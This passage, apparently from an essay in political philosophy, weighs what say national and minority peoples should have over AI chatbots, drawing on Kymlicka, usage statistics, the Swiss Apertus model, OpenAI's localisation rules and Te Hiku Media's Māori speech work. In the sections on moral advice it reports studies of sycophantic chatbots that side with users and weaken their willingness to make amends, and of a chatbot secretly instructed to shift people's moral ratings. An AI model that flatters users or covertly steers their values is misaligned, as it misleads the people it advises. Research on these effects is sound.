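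The finding that Indians gained less speed from each suggestion supports a complaint about fairness, because they gave the suggestions as much attention as Americans did but the product suited them less. The survey comparisons don't yet support any of these arguments. If a model's answers are more secular than Indians' own, that difference doesn't deprive Indians of an option or amount to contempt for them unless the answers have some further effect.

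Miller's argument about shared goods fits the convergence in style best, but the writing experiments measured how far people's writing converged, not whether they regretted it. A people that wants to use this argument should start by asking its members whether they regret the change, since some, such as young Japanese employees who would like to apologise less, might welcome it.

### Comparison with films and television

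Governments and critics worried about Hollywood films and imported television long before chatbots existed. Films and television give many people the same experience. If half of Lisbon watches the same Brazilian soap opera one evening, people can argue about it at work the next day, and a foreign programme becomes part of Portuguese public life. A chatbot answers each person separately, so its answers are less likely to become something a country has in common.

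A film is also easier to recognise as foreign than an autocompleted phrase, because the audience hears the accents or reads the subtitles. The phrase appears inside the user's own sentence and goes out under her name, and her reader may never learn that a model was involved. This gives some reason to expect autocomplete to influence how people write more than films did, though no experiment described here compares the two.

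AI is easier to adapt than earlier imports such as films, which viewers cannot change. A chatbot's users can ask for a different tone, and its developer can change the default for a whole country. Indian developers' experience suggests, though, that changing a model's values is harder than changing its language.

Chatbots are also harder to inspect than films. A minister who wanted to know how American films portrayed his country could watch them, but to find out how a chatbot portrays it, he needs to ask thousands of test questions or see the company's own records.

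## Testing the effect on everyday moral guidance

A minister can put thousands of test questions to a chatbot, but he won't see what people ask it in their own lives, such as whether to forgive a brother. People have mostly taken such questions to relatives, friends and priests, who usually shared their culture. A chatbot may give advice that reflects a different culture. Whether that matters to a people depends on how often its members ask for such advice and what they do with it.

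### How often people ask

The figures vary with what researchers count. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered them by user, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. That count excludes requests for general information or opinions. Many of the 38,000 had little to do with morality. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, 27 per cent were about health and wellness, 26 per cent about careers, 12 per cent about relationships and 11 per cent about personal finance. Relationship questions made up about 0.7 per cent of the 639,000 conversations. Career questions can also be moral ones, for example when taking a job means leaving somebody behind.

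In 2025, Anthropic found that people used Claude for emotional support and personal advice only 2.9 per cent of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. This figure can't be used to show that such use has since doubled, because its category included companionship and role-play and was not designed to capture questions about money or health.

ChatGPT's users send more messages, but a similarly small share are personal. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages by topic and found that 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. The *Harvard Business Review* had named "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI, but the blog post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* points out that this ranking came from online forums such as Reddit, not from people's messages to AI. Still, at the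 volume given in the title of the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, 1.9 per cent is nearly 50 million messages a day.

Surveys produce much higher figures because they count people instead of messages. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* cites a Pew finding that 12 per cent of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance. A teenager who asks one serious question a year and sends a thousand messages about homework could count in Pew's figure and hardly affect Anthropic's. A Basque or Georgian council can't learn from any of these figures how often its own people ask such questions.

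### Whether the advice changes minds

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw an argument for it. Krügel and colleagues told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". The table shows the percentage who then thought pushing him was right.

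| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77 | 23 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78 | 19 |

The advice made a large difference, but its source and whether it included an argument did not. People who followed the advice gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included an argument). Yet they found the same words more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written them (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out and find reasons for it afterwards.

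The experiment took place in May 2023 and used chatbot answers from December 2022, so it is better evidence about people than about current chatbots. The analysis included only the 1,269 participants who correctly remembered who had advised them and what the advice was, and they may have paid more attention to it than others did. Hardly anyone has a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, but a woman who has cared for her mother for ten years may be much harder to influence on what children owe their parents.

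*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Fifty-three young people in Hong Kong rated how immoral each case was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that kept the conversation away from morality. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though that result comes from only 26 people. Ratings of the four cases discussed with the second chatbot hardly changed.

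The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say they checked that this didn't explain the result. A more important limit is that the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary chatbots shift moral views. It does show that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions might be able to shift them, which is as much a reason to worry about one's own government as about a foreign company.

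Ordinary chatbots tend to side with the person typing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's readers had decided that the writer was at fault, the models' answers contradicted them 51 per cent of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. On seven-point scales, people who used the flattering model felt about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and rated its answers as better. The final version, published in *Science* in 2026, reports three experiments and 2,405 participants.

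They note that their human judgements probably reflect American norms, so we can't tell how people in Seoul would judge a model's verdict on a family quarrel. Anthropic, judging its own model with an automatic classifier, found flattery in only 9 per cent of conversations about personal guidance. But the figure was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026), two subjects on which cultures have many norms.

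Some users go further and ask the model to judge their choices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes people who repeatedly ask an AI "is this okay" about their spending, dating and careers, and then adopt its standards. A people might fear this kind of influence most, but describing such conversations doesn't establish how common they are.

People also seem to care about an adviser's reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. In 40 per cent of choices, participants preferred to consult the adviser that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose it more often than the adviser that agreed with them on everything. This fits Kymlicka's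 claim that options have to make sense in terms of what a person already believes, although the study tested individual rather than national values.

All the experiments relied on participants' questionnaire answers. Even *Tailored to you* (2026), which had people use a chatbot for five days, asked them whether they would act on its advice. A better test would recruit people with a real decision to make, give half of them a chatbot with information about local expectations and the other half an ordinary one, and find out a year later what they did and whom else they had asked for advice.

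### Human rights in eight languages

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested whether a model's moral judgments depend on the language of the question. They used an AI model to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In one, the government detains people for long periods without charge, and in another it makes everyone who finishes their education do three months of community service. Some scenarios involved a natural disaster or civil unrest. Translating the scenarios into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu brought the total to 1,152 versions. Eleven models wrote responses to these, and another model scored each response from 1 (strongly rejects the measure) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

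Most models accepted limits on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5, an old model, showed the largest difference, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. A second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, produced a smaller gap, averaging 2.85 in English and 3.39 in Chinese. The models also accepted limits on economic and social rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Instructions affected scores far more than language did. Telling a model to champion either government authority or individual rights moved its English score by 3.1 points on average.

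The study can't show that the models were repeating Chinese and Indian opinion, because the only people who rated scenarios for comparison were four computer science students, who read 20 of them in English. Samway and colleagues also relied on Google Translate. In their Chinese version of a scenario about a hurricane, the word for the "power" that the country has lost means political authority, not electricity. A country that has lost political authority may seem to need a firmer government than one that has lost electricity. Translating the sentence back into English would probably not reveal the mistake, because the word comes back as "power".

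These questions are about governments, so the answers are little evidence about advice on marriage or parents. But they suggest that a user's language can change a model's moral position without anyone having chosen that result. Liberal nationalists have no reason to defend such a difference as respect for culture, because no Hindi speakers asked for a model that is more permissive about detention without charge. A cosmopolitan can fairly complain that the model defends Hindi speakers' rights less strongly.

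### Why moral advice is the hardest case

On Kymlicka's account, people learn what their options are worth from those around them. They learn much of this by asking someone like an aunt or a teacher what to do. If they start asking a foreign company's chatbot instead, the chatbot takes over some of the guidance that, for Kymlicka, is part of what makes a culture valuable. Poor grammar in a chatbot's Basque would not have this effect.

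But moral advice is also where a people has the weakest claim to interfere. A default language leaves the user free to reach any conclusion, whereas a rule about what a chatbot may say on divorce is meant to influence her conclusion. She may have turned to the chatbot because no neighbour could overhear. If her own leaders write the rule, it can easily become an internal restriction on her conscience.

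Liberal nationalists also want people to be able to reconsider the beliefs they grew up with, and outsiders can help with that. A man who regrets taking over his father's farm may learn more from someone who has never thought farms should pass from father to son. So liberal nationalists can't treat every foreign assumption in a chatbot's advice as harmful.

### Moving away from ageing parents

Suppose Nino, a 34-year-old pharmacist in Georgia, has a job offer from a hospital in Hamburg. Her parents are in their late seventies, and her father has started having falls. Nearly everyone she knows expects grown children, especially daughters, to stay near their parents. She asks a chatbot whether she should go.

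In one possible answer, the chatbot assumes that her independence comes first. It tells her that she isn't responsible for her parents' happiness and should look into care homes. In another, it enforces her duty. It tells her that a good daughter doesn't leave, and when she asks about rents in Hamburg, it returns to her father's falls. In a third, it explains what people around her are likely to expect and how her parents might react if she left. It asks whether she has siblings, describes ways to look after her parents from nearby or from abroad, and leaves the decision to her.

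The freedom argument supports the third answer. The answer that puts independence first takes no option away from Nino, but it weighs her options by beliefs she may not hold. Its advice about care homes is useless if there are none nearby or if her parents would see being moved to one as abandonment. The answer that enforces duty is worse on this argument, because it discourages her from considering an option she has.

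If the chatbot puts independence first, the argument from self-respect counts against this only if the chatbot treats Georgian families as backward, for example by calling her parents manipulative simply because they want her at home. The argument doesn't support enforcing her duty, because telling her what a flat costs doesn't demean Georgians.

The best case for enforcing duty comes from Miller's argument about shared goods. If many young people leave, those who stay have more old neighbours to look after, and the expectation that families care for their own may collapse even though most people valued it. Georgians might then have good reason to act together, perhaps by paying family carers or giving them leave from work. They can debate these measures openly and share the cost. A chatbot that steers Nino away from Hamburg without telling her puts the burden on her alone.

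The arguments for self-determination add little, because the decision is Nino's, not Georgia's. A developer needs Georgians' knowledge to write the third answer well, but that doesn't give Georgians authority over what Nino does. If Nino asks her chatbot to hold her to her religious duties, nobody is restricting her, as long as she can change her mind.

Respect for family doesn't settle the question either. Park and colleagues' participants often chose an adviser that started from their values and reached an unexpected conclusion, and Nino might like to hear that a German salary could pay for someone to be with her father every day. A chatbot that flatters its users is less helpful, because it may praise her choice just as warmly whether she sounds eager to go or determined to stay. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in a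 conflict or that person's point of view. Nino's parents aren't in the conversation, so a good answer has to include their point of view.

A more traditional Georgian could object that the third answer isn't neutral, because a duty no longer sounds like a duty when it's presented as a local expectation to weigh against a salary. The objection is fair, and the chatbot could do better by saying that many people would think she owes her parents this whatever she wants for herself. But he can't reasonably ask it to pretend that she has no choice.

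The third answer can also make local opinion look more uniform than it is. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that even a single community may disagree about its values. If Nino's brother would hear much less about duty than she would, the chatbot should say that the expectation falls mainly on daughters. It should also ask about her own family before assuming anything, because her father may have been violent.

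### Should models follow ideals instead?

Someone might object that even the third answer gives too much weight to what people think now. Prevailing attitudes include prejudices, and a model could instead follow the ideals people would hold after careful thought. The title of Kazeev and Phan (2026), *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, suggests this view, but the paper's argument is more moderate.

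Kazeev and Phan argue that developers shouldn't train models to match people's preferences, because people reward flattery and many common attitudes are harmful. For example, they cite an estimate that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. They propose a minimum standard that no culture may lower. A model should aim to be competent, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, and it must be accurate, honest and lawful while doing so.

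Above that floor they want models to adapt, including in the substance of their advice, wherever people disagree and no external benchmark shows that one side is right. One of their examples is the choice between individualism and collectivism. They call advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age "incompetent, not principled." They therefore agree with liberal nationalists on Nino's question.

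Kazeev and Phan also reject a more ambitious version of the ideals objection. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at what humanity would collectively want if people were more rational and better informed. They would leave matters above the floor to pluralism instead of guessing at humanity's final values.

Liberal nationalists can add that people's reflection starts from their own culture. After a year's thought, Nino might conclude that she must make sure someone kind is always with her father, even if it isn't her. A thoughtful Californian might conclude something else without either of them having made a mistake. Until people have done this thinking, someone has to guess what they would conclude. That will probably be the developer, whose guess may simply be its own opinion.

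Liberal nationalists also don't have to defend whatever most people currently think. For Kymlicka, a culture can survive a change in its members' attitudes. In a survey that Kazeev and Phan cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections is common, but it doesn't follow that they like it. Advising a graduate in Beirut to ignore connections would be naive, but a chatbot that helped him bribe an official would support a system he may hate.

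Kazeev and Phan's floor may also protect people less than they hope. They say it keeps a model from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation. But they also say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, so their own test seems to allow a model to adapt on gender roles. A rule about lawfulness would do little to protect a gay teenager in one of the 67 countries where, by their count, gay sex is a crime.

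Liberal nationalists can draw the line more directly, because they accept that individual rights limit what any culture may demand. Nino's chatbot can tell her what the neighbours expect of a daughter. But if her brother takes her passport to keep her at home, the chatbot should tell her that he has no right to it and where she can get help, even if the neighbours support him.

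## Choosing the form of the say and its limits

Nino's chatbot could answer her well without any new law. Its developer would only have to ask some Georgians, including daughters, what families expect, and write better instructions. A Rwandan pensioner whose benefits office had moved to a system with poor Kinyarwanda would need much more.

A people's say can take at least six forms. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are disclosure, consultation, defaults that users can change, public funding, legal duties on companies, and a veto.

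### From disclosure to a veto

Disclosure means that a developer publishes how well its model works in a people's language, what text it was trained on and what instructions it follows. This serves every interest a little, since complaints about stereotypes or bad grammar are hard to check without such information. The developer pays for the testing and may have to reveal information useful to its competitors. Disclosure fails when people can't act on what they learn, as when a Sorb reads that her chatbot scores badly in Sorbian but has no better one to use.

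Consultation means that the developer asks members of the people before it decides. This suits complaints about respect, because members know which nicknames insult them, and it suits moral advice like Nino's. The developer pays fees and loses some time, but consultation also burdens the advisers. If twenty companies want advice on Sorbian, the same few linguists will get twenty sets of questions, perhaps without pay. A company might also pick agreeable advisers or ignore the others, which would be harder if it had to publish the advice and give reasons for rejecting any of it.

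A default that users can change, such as having a library chatbot greet people in Basque, serves a people's shared interest in keeping its language in public use. It costs the developer little if the model already writes good Basque, and a Spanish speaker can switch in a few seconds. The default achieves nothing if nearly everyone switches to Spanish, and it is mandatory in practice if nobody can find the setting. A hidden setting does more harm when the default shapes advice about divorce than when it shapes a greeting.

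Governments can also pay for text, recordings and tests, as Iceland did, or for a whole model. This serves freedom when a service works badly because there is too little text in the language, and it serves fairness when companies neglect a language because it has few speakers. All taxpayers pay, including those who don't care about the language. They may fund a model that nobody uses, or improve a foreign company's product and then pay to use it. But public funding can restrict people less than a legal duty, even when it costs far more, because it doesn't force anyone to use anything.

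A legal duty might require a company to test its system in the local language before a public office buys it, or to provide a telephone line for people the system can't serve. Such duties protect freedom well because they secure access to a service. Companies pay for them at first, then pass on what they can to customers. Quebec and China both impose legal duties, for very different purposes. A heavy duty may drive a company out of a small market, which could leave speakers of the language worse off.

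A veto lets a people's representatives block a product or a particular kind of answer. It fits the view that self-determination is a demand for political authority, which good service can't satisfy. Its drawbacks fall mainly on users, who lose whatever the representatives block, and sometimes on other peoples who share the model. A veto can't improve a chatbot's Sorbian, and a veto over answers gives leaders power over what their members can find out. A veto is much safer when it covers only something the people already holds, such as a community trust's recordings, because withholding those doesn't stop anyone from asking a chatbot a question.

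### The least restrictive form that works

Kymlicka came to accept that there is usually more than one way to respect people's interest in their culture, and Lee denies that people are entitled to the best possible protection of an interest just because it is important. Margalit and Raz require more of a group when its decision is hard to undo or binds people who never agreed to it. Together, these arguments support the rule that a people should use the least restrictive form of say that addresses an effect it has demonstrated.

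Limits on users should count for far more than limits on companies, because the liberal nationalist arguments start from what individuals need. An order to provide a telephone line restricts the company but gives the pensioner another option. An order to stop telling people about rents in Hamburg barely affects the company but greatly restricts Nino.

Under this rule, the Rwandan pensioner has a claim to a legal duty, because neither disclosure nor consultation would get her the benefit. If Indians showed that they regret how AI suggestions flatten their writing, they would have a claim to different defaults. They would have a claim to a legal duty only if companies refused to change the defaults.

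The evidence a people needs for a measure should increase with how much the measure restricts its members and how hard it is to reverse. A ban on foreign chatbots, for example, would need a lot. A language activist might object that the last fluent speakers will be dead by the time anyone has demonstrated an effect. She is right about recordings, which nobody can make later, but recording willing speakers needs little evidence because it restricts nobody.

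Companies could also exploit the rule by insisting that one more consultation will be enough. A people can guard against this by saying in advance what result it expects and by when, then moving to a stronger form if the weaker one fails.

### Apertus, a Swiss model

In September 2025, a team led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. Anyone can download the model, its code and the scripts for rebuilding its training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English. Post-training covered 149 languages and included specially prepared examples in Romansh, the least spoken of Switzerland's four national languages.

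These figures are weak evidence of quality, since many of the 1,811 languages must have contributed very little text. The team's tests covered 94 languages.

For most questions, the team judged answers with an existing model trained on ordinary preferences for correct and helpful responses. For controversial moral, political, social and cultural questions, it wrote an eleven-article Swiss AI Charter, which draws on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. Under one article, people must keep control of decisions and the AI should not make them dependent on it.

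Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then scored possible answers from 1 to 9 on how well they followed the Swiss charter. Training moved Apertus towards answers that scored well compared with ten of its own earlier ones. To check the scoring, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and tested whether its scores fell. This shows that Qwen3-32B can detect flaws it introduced, but a Swiss reader might still think a different answer best respects neutrality.

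The team consulted residents only after it had written the articles. It asked 163 people, recruited online and through a laboratory at ETH, how far chatbots should follow each article. It used the answers of the roughly 88 per cent who passed an attention check. Leaving out those who were unsure, agreement ranged from 92.6 per cent for an article on not giving licensed professional advice to 99.4 per cent for the articles on clear answers and sound reasoning. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

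The survey doesn't show that these values are distinctively Swiss. Almost everyone wants clear answers, and the team didn't survey people in other countries for comparison. When residents ranked the articles by importance, collective decision-making, perhaps the most Swiss of them, ranked relatively low. Romansh is the main language of roughly one resident in two hundred, so even a representative sample of this size would have included only about one Romansh speaker. The team plans to invite other institutions and communities to help revise the charter, which would give them more influence than residents had by rating finished articles.

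It is also unclear whose culture the charter could express. Switzerland is what *Politics in the Vernacular* (Kymlicka, 2001) calls a multination state, in which people live and argue about politics mainly within their own language group. Federalism and neutrality are part of the institutions those groups share. The charter therefore fits Stilz's idea of a people as a group that has built institutions together better than the idea of a people with one culture.

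The larger version of Apertus, after post-training, scored 67.2 per cent on a test of knowledge about Switzerland in English and the four national languages. The best of the other fully open models in the comparison scored 62.2. But Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 74.3, Google's Gemma 3 scored 71.0 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 70.0. Apertus was also much weaker than these three at mathematics and coding. A country that pays for its own model to protect its culture may therefore get one that does worse on questions about the country than a foreign model it could have downloaded for free.

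Apertus does let a Romansh association check what Romansh text it learned from and build a better version. The makers of those other models publish the finished models but not the full training data. This benefit to Switzerland is a good reason for public funding, but it depends on somebody having the skill and money to build on what the team has published.

### What OpenAI lets a country change

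Estonia has chosen to adapt a foreign model for its students. OpenAI's rule is that localisation may change language and tone but not the facts. The table applies this rule to some requests a ministry might make about ChatGPT.

| Request | Does the policy allow it? |
|---|---|
| Follow the national syllabus | Yes, as in the Estonian pilot |
| Address adults formally | Yes, because this is a matter of tone |
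| Leave out a massacre that embarrasses the country | No |
| Leave it out because the law forbids mentioning it | Possibly, but each affected answer must say what kind of information is missing and why |
| Add a statement that the law requires | Possibly, but the answer must identify the addition |
| Withhold safety-critical information, such as what to do after an overdose | No |
| Report students who ask about emigrating | No, if OpenAI keeps its commitments on privacy and mass surveillance |
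| Tell daughters that their duty to their parents comes first | Unclear |

Several of these promises cover only OpenAI's own consumer products. If a ministry built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the red lines would still apply, but the policy includes no promise that users would see a notice when something was missing. A pupil might therefore get less protection from the ministry's chatbot than from OpenAI's own.

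Moral advice is unclear partly because OpenAI is wary of ruling on morality. In explaining its rules for models, OpenAI says that training them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This caution is reasonable, but it leaves more moral decisions to whoever writes the instructions, which in a state school could be a minister.

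The programme is also hard for a people without a state to enter. OpenAI (2025) aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase, and invited interested countries to contact it through their representatives in the United States or its own offices. The Sorbs, unlike Latvia, have no embassy in Washington.

Estonia's influence lasts only as long as OpenAI agrees to it. Switzerland doesn't have this problem, since nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But OpenAI's limits also protect Estonian pupils from their own ministry. If a Swiss government took over Apertus and rewrote the charter to flatter itself, no foreign company could refuse, and only Swiss courts, voters and newspapers could stop it. A national model therefore suits people much better if they can trust their institutions.

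### Selling sovereignty

OpenAI says governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that the company's programme for countries offers them local sovereignty over data and a joint fund to support local start-ups. Storing data at home may protect people's privacy, but it doesn't give a country authority over what the model tells its people.

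The Brazil-based legal scholar Luca Belli calls this kind of labelling "sovereignty-washing". Belli's Carnegie Endowment essay *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026) gives the examples of local cloud services that depend on foreign providers and "national" AI systems built on models that outsiders control. A national edition of ChatGPT would fit the second example.

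Most countries can't build everything themselves, because advanced AI needs specialised chips, huge data centres and enormous sums of money. So Belli proposes understanding sovereignty as agency, the capacity to make choices that matter while depending on others. A country has agency if it can change providers, set conditions, adapt systems to its own language, and take part in making international rules. Governments can protect these choices by requiring companies to let customers move their data and by using open technical standards. Small countries can also buy computing power together.

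On this view, Apertus can count as a success even though its makers used American chips and a Chinese judge, because they can replace the judge. Estonia's arrangement is good if its schools can take their lesson plans and pupils' work to another company next year. If five years of teaching materials work only in ChatGPT, Estonia has lost agency, however good ChatGPT's Estonian is.

Belli warns that a country that uses open software remains passively dependent if nobody there can inspect or modify it. Apertus is therefore more useful to Switzerland, which has the engineers who built it, than it would be to a people of eight thousand with no programmers.

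His proposal is a better guide than the idea of full control, but it leaves out two things that matter to liberal nationalists. He defines sovereignty as a capacity of countries, so Germany could have plenty of it while the Sorbs had no say. His definition also doesn't address how a government should use its agency. A ministry that can easily change providers might choose the one most willing to help it watch citizens. Margalit and Raz's requirement that a group act for the right reasons applies to these choices too.

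### Could each user just choose?

Cosmopolitans may think all these arrangements are unnecessary because a chatbot can adapt to each person. The traditional Georgian can ask for traditional advice, and his sister can ask for something else. Nobody has to decide for anyone else, and a people's majority can't impose its tastes on a gay teenager. For private matters, letting each person choose is the best arrangement available.

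Personal settings work less well for things that people can only have together, such as the Latvian language that the copywriter in Riga reads on the bus. A Japanese employee can set an email tool to add more apologies, but her settings can't ensure that colleagues still expect them or understand what they mean.

Kymlicka also argues that democracy depends on a shared language, because most citizens feel comfortable debating politics only in their own, and debates that cross language lines tend to belong to elites. Even someone who speaks a language well may misunderstand the ritual phrases that fill its political speech. In Belgium, people once hoped that citizens would read a Flemish newspaper in the morning and watch the French news at night, but only a small educated class took up the habit. If he is right, a people needs a common forum in its own language, and millions of private settings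 won't create one.

Kymlicka's argument is about newspapers, broadcasters and parliaments. A government can protect these directly, by funding journalism or requiring ministries to publish in the national language, without regulating the chatbots people use privately. So the argument supports a say over the AI systems that public institutions use, but it supports a say over private conversations with chatbots only if those conversations visibly damage public debate.

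Kymlicka was also writing in 2001, when following a debate in another language usually meant learning that language. A Fleming who can read any French newspaper in good Dutch translation may be able to follow debates that once excluded him. Ritual phrases will still be hard to translate, and he may still be unable to take part in the debates he reads. But if translation keeps improving, democracy may need a single common language less than Kymlicka thought.

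The case for a common rule also lapses wherever people are glad to see a shared norm fade, as some Japanese employees may be.

But personal settings can't remove every collective decision. Somebody has to choose the chatbot's default behaviour and which changes a user may make. OpenAI, for example, doesn't let personalisation override its binding rules. A cosmopolitan who trusts settings is therefore also trusting the company that designs them, unless a law or a people has some influence over that company.

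### What a people owes to others

Every form of say must respect basic rights, including the right to ask questions privately and to get honest information about leaving. It must also respect the rights of minorities. Kymlicka points out that liberal states have always used schools, language laws, the civil service and national media to draw everyone into common institutions that operate in one language. He thinks this can serve good purposes, but is likely to be "oppressive and unjust" without minority rights.

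A national chatbot would be another such tool. If France funded an excellent French model for every town hall in Brittany and nothing in Breton, it would put pressure on Breton speakers even if nobody intended it. A state that uses AI to support its majority's language should therefore support its minorities' languages too. The Apertus team's work on Romansh is a modest example.

A people also has no right to a model that endangers outsiders. A virus made in one country won't stop at its border, so no cultural argument could justify exempting that country from a rule against helping people make one. The same goes for helping people break into a neighbour's hospitals or run a campaign of hatred against a minority across the border.

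It is harder to say who should write the common safety rules. Kymlicka observes that citizens generally accept the authority of bodies above the nation, such as the European Union, only while their own nation consents. A government might therefore reject a global rule on AI because it never consented to it. Other countries can still object to AI that endangers them, with or without that government's consent, but consent matters more where the danger is less clear. For example, a rule against "extremism" might stop a chatbot from explaining what a peaceful Catalan independence party wants. Common rules should therefore cover only serious harms, and the peoples who will live under them should help write them. At present companies write many of these rules, as OpenAI did with its red lines.

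A people's say must also be compatible with global justice. Kymlicka argues that liberal nationalists share most cosmopolitan aims, including human rights, international law and peaceful trade, and differ from cosmopolitans mainly over whether the state should protect national cultures. He would rather call liberal nationalism a redefinition of cosmopolitanism than a rejection of it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues in his contribution to Seyla Benhabib's *Another Cosmopolitanism* (2006) that European institutions hold national citizenship to universal norms without replacing it.

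Kymlicka also thinks rich nations have duties to poor ones. In a footnote on immigration, he considers the argument that open borders threaten the cultures of Western majorities only because Western countries refuse to share their wealth. If they met that duty, far fewer people would need to move. Similarly, with AI, Iceland and Switzerland can pay to improve models in their languages, while speakers of Kinyarwanda, who far outnumber Icelanders, get much worse service. A rich people that spends heavily on its own language has a weaker claim to further protection if it ignores peoples who can't afford any.

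In *Liberal Nationalism, Culture, and Justice*, the philosopher Simon Cushing argues that Kymlicka's defence of culture leads to a "pernicious conservatism" at odds with global justice. He is arguing against the thesis that every nation should have its own state, and a say over a chatbot requires much less than that. But money is limited, and a franc spent on Romansh might help far more people if a Rwandan university spent it on Kinyarwanda. Kymlicka's argument shows that a people can protect its own culture and still do its share for others, but peoples may not do both.

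Publishing the results openly reduces the conflict somewhat. The Apertus team released training material for African languages along with its Swiss work, and anyone may build on it. That costs Switzerland very little, but it doesn't pay Rwandans to record, write and check the Kinyarwanda text that a good model would need.

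## Three claims assessed from start to finish

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has spent years recording, transcribing and checking speech in the Māori language. It now runs its own speech recognition and objects to how OpenAI built a rival system. Quebec's legislature wants people to come across songs and films in French online without having to look for them, and China's government requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". All three appeal at least partly to culture, but the six questions lead to very different verdicts.

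### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Te Hiku has kept recordings of its broadcasts since 1990, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. To make this archive accessible, it needed software that turns speech into text. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, explains that Te Hiku's first model was trained on nearly 400 hours of speech that the community had contributed. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on the website of the chip company Nvidia, reports that some 2,500 volunteers recorded more than 300 hours in ten days.

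*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data later grew to about 5,000 hours. Not all of it is Māori, because the team at one point added 930 hours of English. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, fell from 27 to 10 per cent. A December 2025 podcast with Te Hiku's chief executive, Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), put the model's accuracy at over 90 per cent.

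OpenAI released its own speech recognition model, Whisper, in September 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That is only 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku started with. Four people from Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language project, objected in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023) quotes their main questions: where did the developers get Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result?

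### Culture, ownership or past injustice?

Changing one fact at a time helps show which interest is behind the objection. If Whisper had transcribed Māori perfectly, there would be no complaint about the quality of its Māori, and speakers would have free captions for their videos. But Te Hiku's questions about where the recordings came from would remain, so the objection isn't only about what Whisper does to Māori culture.

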